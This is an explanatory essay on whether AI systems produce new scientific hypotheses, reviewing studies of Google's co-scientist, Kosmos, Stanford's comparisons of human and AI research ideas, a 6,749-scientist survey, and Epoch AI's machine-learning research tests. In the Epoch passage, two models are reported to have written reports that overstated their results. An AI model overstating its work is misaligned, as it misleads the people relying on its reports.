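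Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that AI can act as a "creative engine". A test of this design can show that a system reaches a hypothesis experts value without seeing the answer, but a single case can't show how often that happens. Penadés called this case "the perfect system to test" because all the pieces were available, and said that both his team and Google had been lucky. He had also chosen the question knowing that it had an interesting answer. One of the system's other suggestions was that cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA directly to one another. This may turn out to be better evidence, because the laboratory began testing it without knowing the answer.

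### The seven discoveries of Kosmos

The co-scientist proposes experiments but doesn't analyse their results. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, developed by the company Edison Scientific, that starts from data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature, then uses the results to choose the next tasks. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers.

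A shared record of findings keeps all this work focused on its goal. Mitchener and colleagues call this record a world model, but it is closer to a laboratory notebook than to the simulators that Hassabis and Zahavy want.

"Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery" reports seven discoveries. It describes three as reproducing findings from unpublished or preprinted manuscripts that Kosmos did not look up, and four as new contributions.

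| Subject | What Kosmos found | Relation to human work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling that protects mouse brains | Cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy | Reproduced an unpublished result |
| Perovskite solar cells | Humidity during heating matters most for efficiency | Reproduced a preprint and added one relationship |
| Wiring of neurons in five species | Numbers of connections follow a log-normal distribution | Reproduced a preprint |
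| Scarring of the heart | A protein, SOD2, may reduce it | New support for an existing idea |
| Type 2 diabetes | A protective gene variant may act through the gene SSR1 | New support for an existing idea |
| Alzheimer's disease | The material around neurons declines after the protein tau builds up | A new use of a statistical method |
| Ageing neurons | Some neurons may signal immune cells to remove them | New |

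The last column uses a finer classification, also from Mitchener and colleagues, that makes the results look less original than the summary does. They describe only the last finding as a discovery that human researchers had not made. In the heart study, a person had told Kosmos which software packages to use, and human researchers running the same analysis had also identified SOD2 as the main protein.

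The ageing study is the clearest example of how Kosmos arrives at a hypothesis. Kosmos had to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease begins, are more vulnerable than neurons elsewhere. It compared gene activity in the two groups and found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons. A literature search showed that the gene makes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then found that the gene's activity fell with age. It checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine of them declined too. When flippases fail, a molecule called phosphatidylserine appears on the cell's outer surface, which prompts the brain's immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that this is how ageing neurons in the region are lost, and confirmed that the matching genes in the immune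 cells became more active.

Each step in this chain was known, but the full explanation was apparently new, and Kosmos dropped one idea because the data contradicted it. This is ordinary scientific reasoning, and it produced a real hypothesis. The researchers found the same pattern in a second set of mouse data and a similar one in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. But all of this evidence consists of correlations in gene activity. Nobody has yet shown that the immune cells eat these neurons for this reason, so the hypothesis is plausible but not established.

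Experts checked 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports and confirmed 79.4 per cent of them. The rate was 85.5 per cent for statements about data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those about the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for interpretations that combined the two. These percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations and that experts confirmed 11 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. The low rate still matters because a new hypothesis is an interpretation.

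Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors partly to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and say it lacks "scientific taste". Each report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims apiece, and only specialists can tell which are valuable. People selected the seven published examples in this way, so the examples show that Kosmos can produce a good hypothesis, but the share of its hypotheses that are good is unknown.

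### Si's comparisons of human and AI ideas

A controlled experiment avoids this problem because it includes the bad ideas. For their 2024 paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language models. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and the team rewrote all the proposals in one style to disguise their origin. Seventy-nine researchers then scored them without knowing whether a person or Claude had written each one.

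On a ten-point scale, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference is about 0.45 of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen AI proposal would score higher for novelty than a randomly chosen human one roughly 62 per cent of the time. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most participants thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a ranking program chose among them. The experiment therefore compared ideas selected from a large pool with a single idea from each person. That comparison fairly reflects how people might use such a system, but it is a poor measure of how inventive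 the model and the participants are.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Overall score (out of 10) | As a proposal | After execution | Change |
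|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 |
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 |

Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness also fell significantly more for the AI ideas. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead, but with 43 projects that lead could easily be due to chance. The well-supported finding is that the AI proposals looked better than their results. A proposal can seem original because nobody has combined its methods before, but sometimes that is because the combination doesn't work. Experienced researchers often sense this before they begin, which is a large part of what Hassabis means by taste.

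The reviewers in the first experiment were also experienced researchers, but they didn't sense it. Evidently even people can't judge a proposal just by reading it. The second experiment is therefore by far the better test, but it is expensive to run and used a model from 2024, so its result may not hold for the much stronger systems of 2026.

### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger study than Si's and covers more fields and models, but it doesn't repeat Si's experiment. The team used a model to extract the puzzle addressed in each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and removed any background that gave away the authors' own hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses for these puzzles, and the team asked the authors to rate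 them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied usable ratings.

The scientists rated only the machines' hypotheses, so their scores can't show whether human ideas are better. Nobody carried out the ideas, and people had posed every puzzle. The study can still compare the content of human and machine hypotheses and test whether AI judges agree with experts.

The hypotheses of older chat models closely resembled one another, but those of models that reason before answering were as varied as the human authors' own. All the models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Humans also do this rarely, in 0.8 per cent of papers, but in 90.6 per cent of those cases no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from journals, which seldom publish negative results.

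The models were poor judges. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at no more than 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they scored almost everything as fairly good. They also favoured machine-written ideas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the human authors' hypotheses 4.36, a gap the experts' ratings did not support. These results are a reason for caution about any system that ranks its own ideas, as the co-scientist does. However, the co-scientist compares ideas in pairs and checks them against the literature, while these judges mostly gave single scores. When the judges did compare two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the experts between 53 and 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

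The failure may be fairly easy to reduce. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted new preferences up to 27 per cent better than the leading AI judges. It also agreed with scientists more often than reviewers agreed with each other. So at least part of scientific taste can be learned from examples. Hassabis doubts this, saying that scientists acquire taste fully only by doing research.

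But the taste this model learned is cautious. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as strongly on its probability of being true as on its novelty, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Specialists blamed acid and stress, and many thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. A model trained on those specialists' preferences would have given the idea a low score, but Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

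### Tests in machine-learning research

Machine learning is the easiest science to automate because a system can run the experiments on a computer without human help. The University of British Columbia's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which the university's Jeff Clune developed with the company Sakana AI and others. The system generates an idea, checks the literature to see whether it is new, writes and debugs the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. Clune calls it the first AI to go through the whole process on its own.

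The team sent three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a method for improving how neural networks combine familiar concepts had not worked, which suited a workshop about disappointing results. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. The test therefore showed that a system can produce a complete and passable paper, but it gave little evidence about whether the paper's idea was good.

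Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026. It chose a training method that people had recently invented and two models had not seen, then gave those models the problem the method addresses. A score of 100 per cent would mean that a model's own method improved results as much as the human one. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

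This design removes most of the difficulties in the other tests. The result is a measured number, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of novelty, and the models had to make their ideas work. But the standard was a human success that Epoch picked after the fact. Most human researchers with the same problem and budget would probably also fall short of it, and without knowing by how much, it's hard to say whether 15 per cent is bad. The test also relied on only one method, which is a very small sample.

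In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two looser research questions that human authors had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both results. They may have been strict with answers that differed from their own. Even so, the failure is consistent with Epoch's findings in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task from Epoch's own work, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

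In Epoch's research tasks, the models mostly made errors of judgement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, the same bias that Bao and colleagues measured in thousands of hypotheses. Relying on first attempts particularly hinders invention, since AlphaGo found its best moves by continuing to search after finding an obvious candidate. This fault may also be the easiest to correct, because developers can build a system that keeps searching.

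### New hypotheses and important ones

AI has produced new hypotheses, so the claim that it produces none is literally false. Kosmos's explanation of why some ageing neurons die and the suggestion that KIRA6 might slow a leukaemia were both new, and both had some support from data. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a broader case in *AI Finds A Way*, with 26 examples of AI systems that surprised their developers. They argue that systems which learn from rewards can create new knowledge, because they are rewarded for whatever works, including things no human has tried.

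One case they mention comes closer to changing a field than the biology examples do. Mario Krenn, a physicist then in Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin that assembled simulated laser experiments from standard optical parts. It searched for arrangements that would entangle several particles of light, so that measurements on them would be linked in ways classical physics can't explain. It found one that physicists at first thought impossible. When Krenn and colleagues worked out why the arrangement succeeded, they recognised a forgotten idea from 1991 and developed it into a general principle, entanglement by path identity, which other physicists have since used in real experiments.

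Melvin found the arrangement but did not identify the principle behind it. Human physicists did, and they used it to create many other designs. Similarly, in the gene-transfer case, the co-scientist identified the tails, and the biologists knew what that implied for medicine and evolution. In both cases AI supplied something new and true, and people recognised why it was important. No AI system in the laboratory sciences has yet both produced an idea that changed its field and recognised why it was important.

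So far, this evidence only weakly supports the stronger form of Hassabis's claim, which is about great science. Google DeepMind made the co-scientist available to individual researchers only in 2026, and Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that AI has sped up generating ideas far more than establishing which ones to believe. Marshall and Warren needed about a decade to convince most doctors. If an AI proposed an equally important hypothesis this year, it would probably still be on a long list of untested ideas.
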